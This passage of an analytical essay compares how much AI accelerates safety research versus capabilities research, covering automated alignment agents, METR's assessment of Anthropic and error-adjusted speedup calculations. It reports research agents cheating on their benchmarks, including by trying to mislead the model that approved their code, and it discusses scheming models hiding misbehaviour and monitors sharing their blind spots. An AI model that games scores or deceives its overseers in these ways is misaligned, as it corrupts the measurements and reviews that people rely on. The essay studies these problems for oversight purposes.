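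Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what a developer might do. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 examples. This is impressive if the audit measures what the full training was meant to achieve, but that training also had to address problems outside the ten.

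### Cheating and the limits of a score

An automated monitor scanned the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some had written training data that copied a benchmark's format, and some had tried to mislead the model that approved their code. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 attempts, and none of the methods they reported involved detected cheating.

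The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The researcher and the monitor were the same model, so both might have failed to recognise the same kinds of cheating as wrong, a shared weakness that Bowkis and colleagues predict. But the agents couldn't see the held-out data, so an undetected trick would also have had to improve the model's behaviour on tests they knew nothing about. An independent monitor would still give a better estimate.

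Chen and colleagues present their work as the safer kind of automation because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. They agree the result may not extend to open-ended research, and they don't claim to have refuted Bowkis and colleagues. A person still has to judge whether the ten failures cover what matters and whether good scores predict good behaviour after release. A new or rare failure has no benchmark on which the agents can improve.

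They also suspect that alignment could eventually improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see one. Feedback would then be slow even with a perfect test.

An earlier study by Wen and colleagues (2026) also gave agents an alignment measure to improve, but for a problem that seems much harder to score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers imitate this by having a weak model train a stronger one. The measure, *performance gap recovered*, is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability that this training closes. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the strong model could get 80%, and training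 by the weak model brings the strong model to 75%, the share is 0.75.

Calculating that share requires an answer key. No key exists for a system whose work people can't check, so somebody has to decide how much the imitation reveals about the real case. Wen and colleagues' agents could improve the number without settling that question, and they also tended to cheat. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to invent such measures as well as improve them. A hidden flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that relied on it.

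### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about capabilities research at a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

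METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
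| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The second possibility shows that capabilities researchers depend on proxies too, since a developer can raise a model's benchmark score without making it correspondingly more useful.

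METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then have sped up capabilities progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

Researchers' work must have sped up by more than overall AI progress did, because capability depends on the amount of training compute as well as on methods (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If compute keeps growing at its old rate and the pace of overall progress doubles, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. The factor is 3 if compute and methods used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size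 of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Better methods in turn require both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, and improving methods by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Because each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, Cotra arrives at a speedup of about 10. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report, but their reports are weak support because people judge their own speedup poorly. The estimate also depends on weighting labour and computing equally. If labour mattered twice as much as computing, the same improvement in methods would require only about 3 to 5 times the labour.

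Readers can't check METR's central judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. Cotra notes that the removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its judgement deserves some weight, but it isn't a measurement that others could repeat.

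The assessment didn't measure the pace of safety research. Its estimates concern performance on tasks with clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives this as a reason to doubt how far they apply to more complex work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Even that check would have measured the resources going into safety research rather than its results.

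Press coverage can easily hide this limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A reader could reasonably assume that this speedup includes the work of making the systems safe.

### Missing data on safety teams

Nobody can yet compare METR's factor of 2 with an equivalent figure for safety research. Chan and colleagues pointed out this gap in March 2026, along with a lack of data on how often human reviewers miss AI's errors. They recommend that companies track safety and capabilities research separately. The easiest ways to do this are to evaluate AI on tasks from each field and to survey staff in each. Randomised trials would take much more effort.

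Each method has a weakness when used to compare safety and capabilities research. Evaluations favour tasks that can be scored, so they could make safety research look as easy to speed up as Chen and colleagues' ten failures. Surveys ask people to judge their own speedup, and safety researchers whose errors go undetected would overestimate theirs. Trials with blind expert review would be better, but if a task is hard to supervise because people miss certain errors, the experts would miss them too.

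Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research whose outcome is already known. An evaluator could give an agent the notes and code from a completed project that wasn't in the agent's training data, and compare what it does next with what the human team did. This resembles a shadow evaluation. They also suggest having non-experts work with agents on such problems to see which ways of working lead to the right answer. Matched projects from safety and capabilities research would allow a direct comparison between the two fields, but only on questions that people have already answered.

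Companies would have to supply much of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing. These measurements would be useful, but a safety team could hand most of its work to AI and still produce few findings that survive scrutiny.

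### Easy and hard checks in both fields

The evidence fits a division between easily checked and open-ended work at least as well as one between capabilities and safety. Agents did well on ten safety problems that had benchmarks. In capabilities research, they do well at making programs faster but struggle where success depends on judgement. According to the reference page *METR*, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, work that might take an experienced engineer up to a week. But it judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Reviewers found much the same faults in the shadow evaluations.

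Being easy to check doesn't guarantee that research will speed up much. Agents in InnovationEval had a clear score to improve but still fell far short of a good human method. Capabilities research also doesn't stay easy to measure as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

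Even so, the same AI could speed up safety and capabilities research by very different amounts if their mix of work differs. Suppose AI makes easily checked work four times as fast and open-ended work 1.2 times as fast. If a capabilities team spent 80% of its hours on easily checked work before AI, the same workload now takes 0.8/4 + 0.2/1.2 = 0.37 of the time, a speedup of 2.7. For a safety team that spent 40% of its hours on such work, the speedup is 1.7. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

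Safety results are also harder to judge because a scheming model has a strong reason to do well on a safety test, whereas a model has no obvious reason to do badly on a mathematics benchmark. Chan and colleagues say that safety progress is hard to assess partly because models may hide misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues addressed a related problem by rejecting methods that made larger models more likely to notice they were being tested.

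Users are also more likely to expose mistakes in capabilities research than in safety research. If a capabilities team overrates a new training method, the next model will probably disappoint its users, and the company will lose some money and time. But if a safety team overrates a method for preventing deception, users who are successfully deceived by the model will have no reason to complain. Automated research can speed up both teams' experiments, but only the capabilities team can count on customers to find errors that its own checks missed.

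## How the choice of definition can reverse the comparison

Counting errors lowers the measured speedup more in fields where errors are harder to catch, so the choice of definition can change which field AI seems to help more. The invented example below compares a capabilities task and a safety task that each take a researcher ten hours without AI.

### Two ten-hour tasks

| | Capabilities task | Safety task |
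|---|---|---|
| Hours per attempt without AI | 10 | 10 |
| Hours per attempt with AI | 4 | 2 |
| Hours to check an attempt | 0.5 | 3 |
| Success rate without AI | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Success rate with AI | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| False-pass rate | 0 | 0.4 |

All of these are human hours. Each team checks its work the same way with and without AI, and the check never rejects a correct result.

With AI, 100 attempts at the safety task take 500 hours, including 300 for checking. Fifty attempts are correct, and the check misses 20 of the 50 wrong ones, so the team accepts 70 findings. Without AI, 100 attempts take 1,300 hours, and the team accepts 88 findings, eight of them wrong. Accepted findings per hour rise from 88/1,300 to 70/500, a speedup of 2.1. The other rows work the same way. L is again the harm done by one accepted error, measured in correct findings.

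| What the speedup counts | Capabilities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts completed, ignoring checking time | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Drafts completed and checked | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Accepted findings per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Correct findings per hour | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Correct findings net of errors, L = 1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Correct findings net of errors, L = 2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The first row is output volume, the third is the rate of validated findings, and the last two are rough versions of value uplift. Safety starts with twice the speedup of capabilities. Checking leaves it only slightly ahead, because three more hours add 30% to ten hours of unaided work but more than double the time for a two-hour AI-assisted draft. The order reverses when the teams discard attempts that fail the check, because AI-assisted safety work passes 70% of the time and unaided safety work 88%, while the capabilities team's pass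 rate is the same with and without AI.

In 1,000 hours of safety work, AI adds about 38 correct findings and 34 accepted errors. AI therefore slows the safety task on net once L exceeds about 1.14, the ratio of added correct findings to added errors.

If the check missed more than 68% of wrong safety results instead of 40%, safety would again have the larger speedup in accepted findings per hour, but only because the team was accepting more bad work. Correct findings per hour has a similar weakness. If the safety team stopped checking its results, both with and without AI, its speedup on that measure would be 3.1, even though half of its AI-assisted results would be wrong and the team wouldn't know which ones.

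Psychologists call the number of correct answers per unit of time the *rate correct score*. In *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, Vandierendonck (2021) simulated this score and several others that combine speed and accuracy, to test whether they stay fair when people trade accuracy for speed. Two of the scores were unaffected when the simulation made gains in speed exactly offset losses in accuracy, but every score changed under more realistic models of how people make decisions. Vandierendonck proposes mixing the experimental conditions at random, so that any change in haste affects them all. A trial could mix AI and non-AI tasks in this way, but it would be hard to mix safety and capabilities tasks, because different people usually do them.

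### The same numbers with the fields swapped

Now suppose the capabilities team is looking for ways to train very large models. AI drafts an idea in two hours, but half the ideas fail at full size. The team can't afford to test every idea at full size, so it spends three hours per idea setting up a smaller run and reading the results. The smaller run misses 40% of the failures. The safety team is trying to make a model less sycophantic and has a good benchmark that takes half an hour to run.

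Capabilities research then has the larger speedup in drafts, 5.0 to 2.5, but the smaller one in accepted findings, 2.1 to 2.3. With L at 1, its speedup in accepted findings is 1.1. If the teams also counted money, capabilities would fall behind sooner. A training run that costs as much as 20 hours of a researcher's time raises the cost of a check to the equivalent of 23 hours, so even the speedup in drafts completed and checked is only 33/25, or 1.3.

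Both versions have real counterparts. The safety team's sycophancy benchmark resembles those in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They check whether a metric improved in "number-go-up" work, and whether an experiment was informative and what it predicts in "normal science". In conceptual research, they can only think the argument through. Carlsmith finds the first two kinds in both safety and capabilities research. Safety researchers can drive down a model's rate of reward hacking, and capabilities researchers need taste in choosing experiments as well as a score to raise. Carlsmith still expects safety research to contain more conceptual work, which would make the first version of the example more typical.

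### A reversal from the quality bar alone

The comparison can also reverse when every attempt succeeds and nobody needs to check anything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the capabilities task and the safety task each take four hours to build and run an experiment, then six hours to make the result good enough to use. AI cuts the first part to two hours in the capabilities task and one hour in the safety task. The second part of the capabilities task is tuning, which AI makes three times as fast. The second part of the safety task is working out what the result implies for a larger model, and AI doesn't help with that.

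| Where the bar is set | Hours without AI | Capabilities with AI | Speedup | Safety with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment has run | 4 | 2 hours | 2.0 | 1 hour | 4.0 |
| A quarter of the way through the second part | 5.5 | 2.5 hours | 2.2 | 2.5 hours | 2.2 |
| The result is fit to use | 10 | 4 hours | 2.5 | 7 hours | 1.4 |

AI speeds up safety research more than capabilities research if a result counts as finished when the experiment has run, but less if the result must also be fit to use. Applying the same standard to both fields is harder than it sounds, because each has its own idea of a finished result. If safety researchers stop timing when the experiment has run and capabilities researchers stop when the result is fit to use, the speedups are 4.0 for safety and 2.5 for capabilities. If they swap standards, the speedups are 1.4 for safety and 2.0 for capabilities.

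Using a stricter standard doesn't always change a comparison. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, but they have grown at a similar rate. A forecaster interested only in the growth rate could use either. The choice matters in the invented example because AI's advantage disappears halfway through one task and grows during the other.

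### When the order holds

With h for the hours an attempt takes without AI, a for the hours with AI and c for the hours of checking, the net speedup in either field is

(h + c)/(a + c) × (value per attempt with AI)/(value per attempt without AI)

where the value of an attempt is q − (1 − q)bL, as before. The first fraction corrects the drafting speedup for checking time, and the second corrects it for errors.

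If both fields have the same success rates, false-pass rates and L, the second fraction is the same in both and can't affect the order. The first fraction preserves the order if checking takes the same share of the unaided time in both fields. Equal hours of checking can reverse it when the tasks differ in length. Suppose AI cuts one task from ten hours to two and another from 100 to 25, and each needs a three-hour check with or without AI. Before checking is counted, the speedup is 5 for the short task and 4 for the long one. Afterwards, it is 2.6 for the short task and 3.7 for the long one.

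The order also holds if the field with faster drafts has quicker checks and loses less to errors. It can easily reverse if that field's checks are slower. In the first example, safety's drafting speedup is twice that of capabilities, but accounting for checking multiplies safety's speedup by 0.52 and capabilities' by 0.93, which leaves safety ahead by a factor of only 1.11. The order then reverses if safety loses more than about a tenth of its correct findings because of AI errors, which happens when its success rate with AI falls below 72%, compared with 80% for unaided researchers. A study of 30 attempts would measure that rate only to within about 16 percentage points either way, so it couldn't establish which field was ahead.

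Similar fields keep their order, with one exception. If L is so high that the average AI-assisted attempt does more harm than good, faster drafting does harm more quickly, so two fields that differ only in drafting speed would swap places.

The comparison can also reverse depending on whether speedup means how fast researchers work or how fast research progresses. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast and computing stays the same, research moves only 1.77 times as fast. For research to move twice as fast, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast. Suppose the same formula holds for capabilities research, while safety research depends less on computing and has an invented labour exponent of 0.8. If AI makes capabilities researchers 3 times as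 fast and safety researchers 2.5 times as fast, capabilities research moves 1.8 times as fast and safety research 2.1 times as fast. If safety teams were short of chips, the exponents could easily favour capabilities research instead.

### How much harm an error does

L doesn't affect the ranking in the first example, because capabilities already leads when L is zero and a higher L only widens the gap. But L does determine whether AI helps the safety team at all, and it would also determine the ranking if the two teams were closer. If AI's success rate on the safety task were 76% instead of 50%, safety would lead only when L was below about 1.7.

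Medicine has a similar problem with diagnostic tests, which detect real disease but also lead to healthy people being treated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe *net benefit*, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives at an "exchange rate" found by asking doctors about their choices. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors and patients weigh these harms differently, so Vickers and colleagues plot net benefit over a range of rates and recommend a test only if it does best across the reasonable part of the range.

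One could similarly ask research managers what share of a batch of results would have to be correct for them to want it. An answer of 90% means that nine correct findings just make up for one error, so L is 9. Accepted results do net good if the correct share exceeds L/(1 + L). Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, derives the equivalent rule for patients. In the first example, 71% of the AI-assisted safety results that pass the check are correct, so they do net good only if L is below 2.5. For unaided results, the share is 91% and the limit is 10.

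At an L of 9, the safety team's net output per 1,000 hours goes from about 6 findings without AI to minus 260 with it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a speedup of −42, which is useless because the unaided output is so close to zero. Reporting the two outputs separately is better when L is high.

Carlsmith gives the simplest reason to think L is higher for safety. A company can retry a training run that errors have ruined, but it may not get another chance if errors ruin the case for believing a model is safe.

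Bowkis and colleagues' point about shared assumptions is a second reason. Suppose a company releases a model only if three separate findings all indicate it is safe, and each accepted finding has a 29% chance of being wrong, as in the first example. If the errors are independent, all three findings are wrong 2.3% of the time. If the errors all come from one shared theory being wrong, all three findings are wrong 29% of the time. The expected number of wrong findings is the same either way, but the chance that nothing stops a bad release is 12 times as high with the shared theory. A fixed harm per error can't represent this difference, so even a careful estimate of L could be far too low for a group of related results.

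High stakes alone don't make L high, however, because L is a ratio. If a wrong safety result does 100 times as much damage as a wrong capabilities result, and a correct one does 100 times as much good, L is the same in both fields. The argument for a higher L in safety has to be that false reassurance does more harm than a correct result does good, and this depends on what the company would have done without the result. If it would have held the model back, L is very large, because a wrong finding of safety could cause a disaster while a correct one only allows an earlier release. If it was going to release the model anyway, L is small, because the wrong finding changes little apart from making people complacent, while a correct warning could prevent the disaster.

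Many safety errors are false alarms, which delay a model without endangering anyone, and many safety papers never influence a release. Capabilities errors can be expensive too, if a company commits months of computing to a bad idea. If people learn to distrust AI-assisted safety results, each error can do less harm. But if they discount all such results equally, the correct ones lose value as well, and L hardly changes.

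The arguments for a high L are strongest for the few results that a release decision depends on, and weak for most other safety research. A single L for each field would hide that difference. Either way, the values are guesswork. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, traces net benefit to Peirce's formula, which weighs the profit from correct decisions against the loss from wrong ones, and concedes that in most applications nobody can measure either.

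### What to publish with a speedup figure

Readers can't recompute a ranking from a statement that AI makes safety research five times as fast and capabilities research 2.5 times as fast. For each field, they need the six inputs in the first table, the number of attempts they are based on, and a description of the check. Readers can supply their own value for L, so a company doesn't have to publish one.

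A company can calculate the success rate and false-pass rate from two simpler figures, the share of attempts it accepts and the share of accepted results that a stricter examination later finds wrong. In the safety example, the team accepts 70% of AI-assisted attempts, and 29% of those are wrong. Correct results therefore make up 50% of all attempts, which is the success rate. Accepted errors make up another 20%, out of the 50% that were wrong, so the false-pass rate is 0.4. The company can limit the stricter examination to a random sample of accepted results. If that examination misses some of the same errors as the first check, the calculated success rate will be too high and the false-pass rate too low.

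Chan and colleagues propose ways for companies to collect much of this. Software could record how long researchers spend reviewing AI's output. For a random sample of code changes and analyses, the company would record the type of review, any defects found, their severity and when they were found. The dates matter because last month's errors have had less time to surface than last year's, and the severity ratings would help readers choose L. Chan and colleagues warn that a company's checks may be better at catching human errors than AI's, which would make AI-assisted work look too good. They also expect companies to consider the defect figures sensitive, and suggest sharing some measures only with outside auditors or government officials.

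The list of tasks matters as much as the error rates. The engineer in METR's (2026) example had a speedup of 1.67 on old tasks and 3 on new ones. If a safety team and a capabilities team both had these gains, but the safety team reported the first figure and the capabilities team the second, the capabilities team's speedup would seem almost twice as large. METR adds that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks, so a label such as "old tasks" is not enough without the list.

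A trial should also report which tasks participants left out. Some developers in METR's (2026) second trial said they had favoured tasks that suited AI agents. If researchers in one field do this more than those in the other, the comparison will partly measure their choice of tasks.

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that AI's effect on the overall pace of its progress was "well short" of a doubling, while Kwa estimates that Anthropic's researchers work about 2.5 times as fast with AI. Kwa suspects that the two figures measure different things. By Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of 2.5 for researchers would mean about 1.7 for research, which is at least below 2. But Anthropic hasn't published how it reached its estimate, so Kwa can't check whether the difference in what was measured explains the gap.
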